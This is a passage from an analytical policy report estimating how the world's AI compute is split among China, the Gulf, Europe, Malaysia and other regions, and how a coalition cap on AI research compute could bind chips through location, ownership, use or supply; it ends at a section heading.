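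Sales then picked up and stopped again. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that it was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its forecast. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* relays Reuters reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

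These figures are hard to reconcile. At $25,000 each, the price of the H100s in one of Epoch AI's smuggling cases, $2.4 billion would buy about 100,000 chips, far fewer than 600,000. Nvidia may not have booked most of the Hong Kong chips as sales to China, or the 600,000 may be too high. If the chips exist and Beijing let them all in, China's stock would rise by about a sixth, adding a little over one percentage point to its share of the world's AI compute. That would only slightly raise the share outside the coalition, but Beijing could do it in weeks, much faster than anyone could build factories.

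The latest American rule, in force since 19 November, tightens export controls. It requires a licence to ship advanced chips to any data center in the world that provides more than a small amount of computing to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as destinations with a high risk of diversion. American-headquartered buyers in those countries need no licence, but shipments to them must be reported monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also affects Chinese chip design, because factories need a licence to transfer advanced chips made for designers that the US has not approved.

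How much the rule changes depends on enforcement, which ChinaTalk doubts. About a week after the rule came out, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had lobbied for the H200 sales. At the start of December, the policy of case-by-case H200 licences still seemed to be in place, and there had been no announcement that Nvidia had resumed shipments.

### What limits Chinese production

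Without imports, China would depend mostly on Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so its output would total 23 million H100-equivalents, against 880,000 for Huawei. Huawei would therefore produce under 4% as much compute as Nvidia, or 6% if every uncertainty were resolved in Huawei's favor.

Part of the problem is manufacturing the processors. US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, out of China. The main Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC, and Epoch AI expects it to remain that far behind until at least 2030. SMIC also loses more chips to defects. Heffernan cites a CNAS estimate that 26% of SMIC's chips at this level work, against 90% at TSMC. At those rates, SMIC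 must process about three and a half times as much silicon to get the same number of working chips. Larger chips are more likely to contain a defect, which is probably why Huawei made the processors in its newest chip, the Ascend 950, about 40% smaller than those in the 910C.

Memory is the tighter limit for now. AI chips rely on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor so that data can reach it quickly. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks before the US banned such sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only recently begun to make HBM in quantity. Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 production shows how much it still depends on foreign memory.

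| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI projects that Huawei's output could be around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei had only Chinese HBM. Huawei would then make about 1 million H100e in 2028, hardly more than in 2026, while Nvidia's output would approach 100 million. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and Nvidia's chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte of memory, so Nvidia's output is about 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 the memory gap would narrow to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte would grow to 9 times, so its output would still be about 100 times Huawei's.

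These percentages compare two companies, so they aren't China's share of world compute, but they suggest that share is falling. If the world stock grows 2.6 times in 2026, it will gain about 35 million H100e, and Huawei will supply about 2.5% of that. The other Chinese designers would add perhaps another percentage point at most. With Chinese production alone, China's share would therefore fall well below 10%, but foreign chips, legal or smuggled, keep it higher. IFP's forecast also implies a falling share. Excluding rented chips, China's stock grows from 3.6 million to about 6 million H100e by the end of 2027, while the world total more than doubles every year.

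### The case that China will do better

There is reason to expect Huawei to make more than 1% of what Nvidia does. Epoch AI's 2028 projection assumes no foreign memory, which has never yet been the case. Epoch AI also considers an optimistic case in which China's memory industry can process 2 million wafers (discs of silicon) a month by the end of 2030, well above the 1.4 million in some estimates, and 30% of them go to HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That is more than ten times the 2028 projection and 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028, though Nvidia will presumably be making more by 2030.

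H100e may also be the wrong measure for AI research inference. A model generating text must repeatedly read its parameters from memory, so memory bandwidth often limits inference more than arithmetic does. Measured by bandwidth, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Epoch AI also finds that the Ascend 950DT, at an assumed price of $20,000, may provide as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. A fleet of these chips could run more AI researchers than its H100e figure implies, but Huawei's output would still be small relative to Nvidia's.

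Huawei's strongest area is probably linking chips together. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips in a single fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and Huawei plans systems of 8,192 chips. Epoch AI cautions that chips far apart in a network that large may communicate slowly, and Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how slowly. ServerNews reports that Huawei now expects to release the Ascend 960DT, a chip for training models, in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned.

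Software has been a serious weakness. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. The software could improve with use. Beijing has told new data centers that receive state money to install only Chinese chips, according to Reuters reporting that Heffernan cites, and the problems their developers run into should help Huawei fix its software. There are claims that it has already improved. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that is technically plausible.

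*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 paper from the think tank CSIS, argued that export controls could at best slow China's chipmakers, not stop them. That is compatible with Epoch AI's numbers, which show a slowdown of several years. Most of the developments that could speed up China's compute growth would have their main effect after 2028, apart from more smuggling and a change of mind in Beijing about imports. If a cap were adopted in 2027, China would probably have a stock of several million H100e that was growing more slowly than the world total. A cap meant to last into the 2030s could not rely on that slower growth continuing.

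### Horinger, a leading Chinese site

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is an example of a large Chinese site. Epoch AI tracks it with satellite images, using the cooling towers to judge which buildings are running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity in August 2026 at 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts, and its cost at $6.4 billion.

| Date | Buildings running | Compute (H100e) |
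|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 2 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 3 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (projected) | 4 | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (projected) | 5 | 141,000 |

Epoch AI calculates that Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest site in the world. This implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100e, somewhat below the 1.6 million that the trend in record sites suggests. Horinger is now about as large as Google's Nebraska site was when it held the record in August 2024, so by this comparison a leading Chinese site is about two years behind. Horinger draws 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, roughly three times the world average of 0.7, although the two figures may not cover the same equipment.

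Epoch AI estimates the site's size at 81,000 H100e by multiplying the number of chips each building can hold by 76%, the reported occupancy of server racks in the Horinger area. If Huawei fills more of its racks than its neighbours do, the site is larger than that. An unconfirmed report has the campus growing to as many as 50 buildings, but only one new building was under construction in August.

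### Spread among companies, and what pooling would take

Horinger, where Huawei owns the chips, holds only about 2% of the compute in China. Little is known about who owns the rest, because Epoch AI puts all Chinese buyers into one category and has left the breakdown by company for later work. The partial evidence suggests that the large internet companies hold much of it. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would together spend about $102 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with $764 billion for the five largest American companies. Alibaba and Baidu also design their own chips. Smuggled chips are probably more scattered, since the vendors that reporters found in China often sold a few hundred at a time.

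This matters for a cap because a government outside the coalition might pool its companies' chips for one national research effort. China would need to pool about a third of its 3.6 million H100e just to match Colossus 2. Beijing has some of the powers it would need, since it decides which companies may import H200s and can tell data centers that take state money what to buy. Taking over chips that private companies use to serve customers would go much further, and the companies would lose revenue and perhaps users.

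The state does have experience coordinating data centers. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a national programme called "East Data, West Computing", which aims to expand the country's computing capacity. In 2023, a year into the programme, China had 14 national supercomputing centers, 60 centers for AI computing and 633 other large data centers. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a test network, switched on in December 2025, that connects computing sites in 40 cities. Introl, a data-center contractor, repeats the project's claim that the network achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. Even so, running a test network is much less than running the country's commercial chips as one system.

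How hard it would be to pool China's chips depends on their use. Training one large model across many sites is hard because the chips must exchange data constantly, and it is harder still if some are Nvidia's and the rest come from ten or so Chinese designers, each with its own software. Running models as AI researchers is much easier to spread out, because each copy can run on chips in one building and the copies need to send each other only text and code. It would still need software that runs the same model on each kind of chip, but not a fast national network. A Chinese government that wanted more automated research could therefore start with whichever large sites it could persuade or order to take part, without the scattered chips.

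## AI compute in the Gulf, Europe and other countries

By the customs count, about 18% of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China. In mid-2026 this was a little over 6 million H100e, almost twice China's stock. The share has probably been shrinking. In the yearly figures that Banyan Hill reproduces, countries outside the United States, including China, received 37 to 40% of new compute in 2022–24 but only 22% in the first half of 2026.

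The effect of a cap depends on who uses the chips as well as where they are. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) separate the parts of the AI industry that a country's companies run from the parts located on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine of the recorded positions and Swiss territory hosts only one, while Vietnamese companies hold one and Vietnamese territory hosts four. A similar distinction applies to AI compute. Britain is home to Google DeepMind, whose researchers can use Google's chips in other countries, while Malaysia has very large data centers whose main customers are probably Chinese.

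### Announced and operating capacity

Governments and companies give the size of planned data centers in gigawatts, which have to be converted to H100e. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, estimates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts in December 2025. Each chip is rated at about 2.5 H100e, so a new site needs about 0.8 kilowatts per H100e, and one gigawatt runs about 1.25 million H100e.

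| Country or region | Operating | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, including the UK | About 2 GW by the end of 2026 | About 21 GW by 2031, including existing sites |
| Malaysia and Indonesia | About 1 GW, rented by Chinese companies | No reliable total |
| United Arab Emirates | Under 0.35 GW in 2025, for data centers of every kind | 5 GW |
| Saudi Arabia | No reliable total; 14 MW of new chips due by the end of 2026 | 3.5 GW |
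| South Korea | No major known site in June 2026 | 4 GW |
| Australia | No major known site in June 2026 | At least one project of about 1 GW |
| India | No reliable total | 5 GW |
| Canada | No reliable total | 3.6 GW |
| Brazil | No reliable total | 2.5 GW |
| Japan | No reliable total | Sites of several hundred MW |

Most of the announced figures come from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI. The forecast lists gigawatt-scale projects in six countries (the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil) totaling almost 24 GW. If filled with current chips, those sites would hold about 30 million H100e, nearly as much as the world's entire stock in mid-2026.

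The same forecast puts the world's AI compute at about 370 GW by 2031, so the six countries would have about 6% of it if they built all 24 GW they have announced. Europe 2031 nevertheless expects the countries outside the United States, China and Europe to reach about 11%, or 41 GW. That would take another 17 GW from smaller sites and from projects nobody has announced yet. The forecasters expect multi-gigawatt projects in these countries to be riskier than those in the United States or Europe.

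### The United Arab Emirates

The largest of these plans is a campus near Abu Dhabi, which the U.S. and Emirati presidents unveiled in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the campus as the largest such deployment outside the United States. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster costing about $30 billion. G42, an AI company controlled by the Emirati president's brother, is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

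The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE were due in 2026. In late October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) called its progress unclear, and everything beyond the first gigawatt was still only planned. *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, a report in the Colombian newspaper El Colombiano, called the 200 MW almost finished. When it opens, this part of the site should hold about 250,000 H100e, roughly half a percent of the world's stock.

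Electricity use gives a rough ceiling on the Emirates' AI compute in 2025. All data centers in the country used about 3 terawatt-hours that year, according to The National, an average of about 340 MW. If they had held only modern AI chips, the country would have had about 430,000 H100e. The real number was probably much lower, because many data centers do ordinary cloud computing.

The country is also building less new power than the full campus would need. At full load, the 5 GW campus would use about a quarter as much electricity as the whole country used in 2025. Two large projects are under way. A solar and battery plant should supply 1 GW around the clock from 2027, and a 1 GW gas plant is meant for data centers. Together they could run at most two fifths of the campus, and only if no other customer used the solar power.

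Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that Stargate UAE will be able to connect every government agency and business in the Emirates to the most advanced models. That would be inference for customers, which a cap on research inference would not restrict. As one of the partners, OpenAI could still use some of the chips for research.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's main builder of AI compute is Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Its plans are much larger than its chip orders. The table combines figures from EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) and from an investment blog, Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

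| Stage | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Nvidia chips due in the last quarter of 2026 | 14 MW (about 6,000 chips) |
| Chips covered by a loan signed in November 2026 | About 25 MW |
| Nvidia chips planned in total, the rest arriving from mid-2027 | 84 MW (about 27,000 chips) |
| Data center under construction at Oxagon, on the Red Sea | 100 MW |
| Target for 2027 | 1.7 GW |
| Target for 2030 | 3 GW |
| Target for 2034 | Over 6 GW |

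The Nvidia chips amount to about 5% of the 2027 target. Humain may get closer than that because it also has agreements with other chip companies, including AMD. But its only large customer at Oxagon so far, a European company called Nebius that rents out AI chips, has signed a preliminary framework, with capacity arriving from the end of 2027. The site's planned size is 1.5 GW, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026), and builders have started on a fifteenth of that.

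Humain's borrowing follows the same pattern. In November it agreed to borrow up to $293 million for chips and up to $373 million for substations and power lines that could serve 1 GW. Nexithon Technologies thinks Humain is betting that grid connections will become scarcer than chips. It could also be that Humain finds it easier to get permission to build power lines than to get chips.

Foreign companies would use much of the capacity. Humain has set aside 50 MW of the 84 MW of Nvidia chips for an American customer it has not named.

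### Export licences for the Gulf

Both Gulf countries need American permission to import the best chips. In return for access, the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centers, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Under the American rule of November 2026, shipments to the Emirates need a licence unless they involve only companies that Washington has approved in advance, according to Holland & Knight. The rule also restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and Saudi Arabia is in one of those groups.

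The Commerce Department does not publish individual licences, so nobody outside government can total the chips it has approved for the Gulf. Deliveries are a better guide, and so far they are small. Washington could slow either country's growth by approving fewer licences, but it could not take back chips that had already arrived.

### The effect of the Iran war

The war began in February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran from the air. Iran then fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April the Iranian armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video with a map of where it was supposedly being built. Two people told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air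 Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

In September, six people familiar with the project told Reuters that Emirati authorities were reviewing the plan for the 5 GW campus. Four of them expected a network of data centers around the country instead of one site, and officials were considering air defences and building some of the facilities underground. Reuters reported that the first phase would go ahead with some extra protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and El Colombiano quotes an executive at a state AI company who said that it "never stopped". Both companies have an interest in reassuring investors, but their statements are consistent with what Reuters reported about the first phase.

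Spreading the campus across several sites would make it more expensive, because each site needs its own grid connection, cooling and backup power. As with China's scattered chips, it would also hinder training large models much more than running AI researchers.

Data centers across the region remain under threat. In October a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned that they could become targets if the fighting resumed. Epoch AI judged in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route out of the Gulf, probably wouldn't derail the worldwide growth of AI compute but could slow data-center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Some of that investment goes to American sites, so the war could slow projects there too.

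Phillips-Robins and colleagues tried to put a value on the risk by modelling the return on a 100 MW data center in ten countries. The return was highest in the Emirates and the United States. With a delay of a year and a half because of the war, the Emirates dropped to fourth, still ahead of most of the countries in the model, so investors might well stay. But the model covers only delays, not the chance that a missile destroys the building.

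### Europe and the United Kingdom

Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute, down from 6 or 7% in early 2025, according to Europe 2031. The AI data centers of at least 10 MW in its database total about 2 GW by the end of 2026. At 0.8 kilowatts per H100e, that is 2.5 million H100e, or 4 to 5% of a world stock that should be around 55 million by then. But the forecast also has the world at about 30 GW at the start of 2026 and growing about 2.2 times a year, which would make Europe's 2 GW about 3%. The European and world totals are both rough and may not count the same equipment, so Europe's share is best treated as 3 to 5%.

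There is another reason to suspect that 5% is too high for Europe. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that all the major publicly reported AI data centers in Europe together appear to have less computing power than Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which had about 300,000 H100e in June 2025 and may have grown a good deal since. A 5% share would have been about 1.75 million H100e in mid-2026. Unless New Carlisle had become several times larger by then, either most of Europe's AI chips are in smaller clusters and cloud companies' ordinary data centers, or Europe has fewer chips than the 5% implies.

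Europe has so little AI compute partly because it has no AI company that buys chips on anything like Google's scale. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, five times as much as all of Europe hosts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also conclude that subsidies would have to be very large to change where companies build, because chips and servers make up most of the cost of a data center and cost about the same everywhere.

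The other reason is that European projects start slowly. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its "AI gigafactories", a programme of large computing sites. The first Nvidia chips arrived in Abilene that month. By December Abilene had 100,000 of them, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals. In June 2026, more than a year after the programme was announced, nobody had begun to build a gigafactory. Companies can build without waiting for the Commission, but they still face slow permits and grid connections, and Germany is the slowest of the ten countries in the Carnegie model.

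Most of Europe's AI compute is now in the Nordic countries. Europe 2031 forecasts that France will hold 37% of the European total in 2031, and Norway and Germany 9% each. The largest sites would be gigawatt-scale projects in France and Portugal, and there would be sites of more than 500 MW in Britain, the Netherlands, Italy and Romania. Europe's share of the world's AI compute would rise to 8% in 2028 and fall to a little over 5% by 2031, because other regions are also building. These forecasts assume that companies carry out most of the projects they have announced.

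A much more ambitious European policy might raise Europe's share of the world's AI compute to 15% by 2031, but the forecasters don't think it would raise the world total. Chip factories are already running close to their limit, so other buyers would get fewer chips. Most of Europe's extra chips would otherwise have gone to the United States, whose share would fall by about nine percentage points. The shift would make little difference to the amount of compute covered by an American cap if Europe had joined it, but if Europe had stayed out, the share outside the cap could grow by nearly nine points.

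### Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia

The largest known group of new AI sites outside the United States and China is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Singapore paused approvals of new data centers from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much land and power, and operators built in Johor instead. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, counts three large sites there whose tenants are probably Chinese. DayOne, based in Singapore, runs two of them, and Bridge Data Centres, backed by the American investment firm Bain Capital, runs the third. Most of the other overseas compute that Epoch AI links to Chinese tenants is at a site Oracle runs on Batam, an Indonesian island also near Singapore.

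Between January and October 2026, the Johor and Batam sites added about 700,000 H100e, which was about 3% of the AI compute added worldwide in those months and nearly three times what the first part of Stargate UAE should hold. The sites received much less publicity than Stargate, so a ranking of countries based on announcements would probably have missed their importance.

The customs count's 18% includes these chips, but the people using them are mostly in China. Chinese companies rent roughly 1.2 million H100e abroad, so about 2.5% of the world's AI compute is outside China but used by Chinese companies. Nearly all the rented compute that Epoch AI can locate is in Johor and Batam. Adding China's rented chips to its domestic stock would count them twice unless they were subtracted from the Malaysian and Indonesian totals. The tenants may not use all of the chips for AI development. DayOne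 gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and some of that customer's chips may be used to recommend videos.

The US rule from November puts this arrangement in doubt. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies must get licenses by mid-February 2027 or they may be unable to import more chips. Oracle had already canceled a planned five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials objected. The Commerce Department also returned, without a decision, applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Those chips would have roughly doubled the compute that Chinese companies use abroad.

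The rule exempts chips that a data center uses only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank videos. A generous reading of this exemption could cover much of DayOne's business. The chips already in Johor will stay there either way. If the Chinese tenants left, the operators would look for others, and a cap might or might not bind the new tenants.

An official count of the AI chips in Malaysia may become possible. In November Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), an article from The Vanguard USA, a small news site. If Malaysia publishes the results or shares them with other governments, they would also help show how many servers stay in the country and how many are smuggled on to China.

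### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

These three countries matter more for making AI chips than for using them. Taiwan makes or packages nearly all advanced AI chips, and South Korea supplies much of their memory. Taiwan's own AI compute is hard to estimate because chips that stay on the island after packaging never appear in the export records that analysts follow. An estimate has to start from production and subtract exports. Only a very small share of the chips stay, so a small error in the export figure could change Taiwan's total a great deal.

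South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of operating AI chips in June 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, but developers there have announced two sites of 3 GW and 1 GW. The 3 GW site alone would hold almost 4 million H100e, more than China's domestic stock in mid-2026. South Korea seems unlikely to fill a site of that size within a few years when it had no known large site in 2026, though its large industrial companies could pay for part of it.

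Japan is best known in the AI boom as an investor. SoftBank is a partner in OpenAI's Stargate project in the United States and in its offshoot in the Emirates, so Japanese money is paying for compute in other countries. Europe 2031 mentions Japan among the countries with plans for sites of several hundred megawatts. Users of the Japanese sites would probably include Japanese companies and the Japanese customers of American cloud providers, which already run data centers in the country.

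### India, Canada, Australia and Brazil

India has the most announced capacity of the four, with one project of 3 GW and two of 1 GW. The largest matches a plan by Reliance Industries, an Indian conglomerate, for a site at Jamnagar in Gujarat. Google has announced a gigawatt-scale site at Visakhapatnam on the east coast. Reliance wants to sell computing in India, while Google could use its site for its own products as well as for cloud customers.

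Announced projects total 3.6 GW in Canada and 2.5 GW in Brazil, with two projects in each country. Advanced chips sold to Brazil now need an American licence unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States, which favours sites run by American companies over those run by Brazilian companies. Canada faces no such requirement and ranks close behind the United States in the Carnegie model.

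Australia had no known major site operating in June 2026. It has a gigawatt-scale project, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect this and a similar French project at best to match what the industry's leaders built years earlier. The world's stock of chips doubles every nine months, so a site that opens three years late will hold about a sixteenth of the share of world compute that it would have had on time. This is a reason to discount every plan in the table, even if every site is eventually built.

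### How much of the 18% the known sites explain

The sites and estimates for single regions account for less than half of the compute outside the United States and China.

| Region | Approximate share of world AI compute |
|---|---|
| Europe | 3–5% |
| Malaysia and Indonesia (chips rented by Chinese companies) | 2.5% |
| United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Under 1% |
| All other countries, and chips that analysts cannot place | 10–12% |
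| Total outside the United States and China | 18% |

The remainder comes to about 4 million H100e in mid-2026, or over 3 GW. It would have to be in Japan, Taiwan, India, Canada, Singapore, Israel and dozens of other countries, none of which has a publicly known site close to that size. Lists of large clusters also suggest a smaller figure. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Japanese bank MUFG, has a chart that gives the European Union less than 5% and all other countries except the United States and China another 5%, for a total of at most 10% rather than 18%.

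Small installations probably explain some of the difference. Cloud companies have AI chips in ordinary data centers in many countries, and universities, banks and governments buy a few hundred at a time. These installations rarely make the news, but customs officials still record the chips.

Chips in transit may explain much more of the gap. The world added over 2 million H100e a month in the first half of 2026. Many of these chips go from Taiwan to a third country, where a manufacturer builds them into servers and ships them to the buyer. If chips spent an average of six weeks there, over 3 million H100e would have been in assembly countries at any time, and a count taken on a given date would assign them to those countries. This is only a guess about how the customs data records these chips, but it would account for most of the gap. Most of the chips would then be on their way to American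 buyers, and the share of compute in use outside the United States and China would be nearer 10% than 18%.

### Developers and hosts

Few of these countries have companies that could do frontier AI research with the compute located there. In South Korea, large companies such as LG and SK Telecom develop their own models and could pay for more compute. France has Mistral, probably the strongest developer in the European Union, and Canada has Cohere, which mainly serves businesses. The United Arab Emirates has a state research institute that publishes the Falcon models. Any of these developers could use models as AI researchers on its own chips, but none has had close to as much compute as the leading American companies.

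Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, has more experience of frontier research than any other developer in these countries, but Google owns it and supplies its chips. Its British researchers could therefore lose their compute under an American cap even if the United Kingdom had not joined the coalition.

Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil mainly host computing for foreign companies, as does Saudi Arabia for now, although Saudi Arabia's Humain also develops Arabic-language models. The likely Chinese tenants in Johor, Malaysia, include some of China's leading AI developers, so frontier researchers in China probably already have access to a large stock of chips in Malaysia.

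## Which chips a coalition could bind

A rack of Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia, may belong to a Singaporean operator and be used by a Chinese developer. The governments of Malaysia, Singapore, China and the United States, where Nvidia is based, would then each have some power over it. Whether a cap would bind the rack depends on which of them had joined the coalition and how far each could use that power.

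### Four grounds of control

Location is the simplest ground for binding chips. A state can regulate every chip on its territory, whoever owns or rents it, and can send inspectors or cut the power. Ownership lets a state bind the chips its companies hold anywhere in the world. A state can also bind chips through their use, by applying the cap to developers headquartered on its territory, including when they rent chips abroad. Supply is the least direct ground. A state may control a chip's sale because its companies designed the chip or because the factory used the state's technology, and it can then make buyers accept a cap as a condition of sale.

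The table shows how much AI compute each ground for binding chips would leave outside a cap if only the United States adopted one. The figures are for the end of 2025, when the world had about 22 million H100e.

| Ground | Chips that Washington could claim | Outside share |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Chips in the United States | About 32% |
| Ownership | Chips that American companies own anywhere | 9–29% |
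| Use | Chips that American developers and other American customers run anywhere | At least 12% |
| Supply | Chips that American companies designed | About 4% |

The location figure comes from the customs count, in which about 15 million H100e had gone to the United States by then. The higher ownership figure counts only the five largest American owners, and the lower one is based on the assumption that Americans own all chips not owned by Chinese entities. The 12% figure for use includes China's domestic stock and the roughly 500,000 H100e that Chinese companies were renting abroad. Including developers in Europe, the Gulf and elsewhere would raise it, but nobody has measured by how much. The supply figure counts only chips from Chinese designers.

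The ground that leaves the least compute outside the coalition is also the hardest to enforce. The United States can inspect a data center in Tennessee, but if a buyer in Jakarta breaks the terms of sale, its main remedy is to refuse the buyer's next order. The grounds also overlap, so the shares can't be added together. A government that used all four would miss only the chips that none of them covers, most of which are in China.

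### Five American owners

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, which Epoch AI divides among owners using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' reports and its own study of large data centers.

This 71% is close to the 72% of compute that the customs count places in the United States, but the two figures count different chips. The five companies own chips in many countries, and other companies, including xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave, own large fleets in the United States. At the end of 2025, about 68% of the world's compute was in the United States, so even if the five had owned all of it, they would have needed another 3% of the world's compute abroad to reach 71%. That gap is well within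 the error of either estimate, but the true share of American-owned compute abroad is probably higher, since the five do not own every chip in the United States.

Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026). OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets its from Google and Amazon. If a cap applied only to owners, the duty would fall on cloud companies, which know how many chips a tenant rents but may not know what the tenant runs on them. A cap on users would reach OpenAI and Anthropic directly, wherever their chips are. Since most of the leading developers are American, use is probably Washington's most valuable basis for jurisdiction, with the cloud companies as a backstop that could cut off a tenant.

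On 20 November 2026 President Trump proposed using ownership for a different purpose, saying that American companies building data centers in other countries would face "a tremendous tax" because China would otherwise take the data centers over. Daly and Cooper (2026), in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, report that he gave no details of enforcement and had not yet told his own officials. Bragg (2026), in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, notes that the proposal came weeks after data centers had become a midterm issue. It may therefore have been aimed at voters more than at China. If Congress or the president imposed such a tax, more American chips would stay in the United States, where a cap is easiest to enforce. But foreign operators might build the overseas sites instead, and Washington could then no longer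 regulate those sites through their owners.

### Four hard cases

The next table assumes again that only the United States has adopted the cap.

| Case | Location | Ownership | Use | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud region in Abu Dhabi | No | Yes | American customers only | Yes |
| Chinese company renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia | No | Only if the operator is American | No | Mainly for new chips |
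| Saudi state company with licensed American chips | No | No | American tenants only | Yes, through licence terms |
| Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia | No | No | No | No |

If an American company ran a cloud region (a group of data centers that serves one area) in Abu Dhabi, the US government could order it to apply the cap to every customer there, including Emirati ones. The Emirates control the site and its electricity, and could respond by requiring the company to serve local developers without the cap. The company would have to break one government's rules or leave. It would probably side with the US government, since most of its chips are in the United States. Stargate UAE is a weaker case for American control because the Emirati company G42 is building it. The US government would have to rely on OpenAI being based in the United States and on the chips' US origin.

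In Johor, Malaysia, the largest operator with Chinese tenants is Singaporean, so Washington's only strong basis for binding the chips there is its control over their supply. Binding them would be much easier if the operator were American. Oracle, for example, gave up a lease to Tencent under American pressure. The most effective step would be for Malaysia to join the coalition, which could then bind every chip in Johor by location, without needing to know who designed it.

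Humain, the Saudi state company, owns or will own its Nvidia chips and is based in a country that might well stay outside the coalition. While Humain is waiting for deliveries, Washington can use its control of supply as leverage, and about five sixths of the company's planned Nvidia chips are not due until mid-2027 or later. Once they have all arrived, that leverage will depend on whether Humain wants the next generation.

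The coalition could not bind the Huawei chips at Horinger through their location, design or ownership, because they are in China and Huawei designed and owns them. Export controls limit how many more chips Huawei can make, but not how existing ones are used. Only the Chinese government could apply a cap there.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

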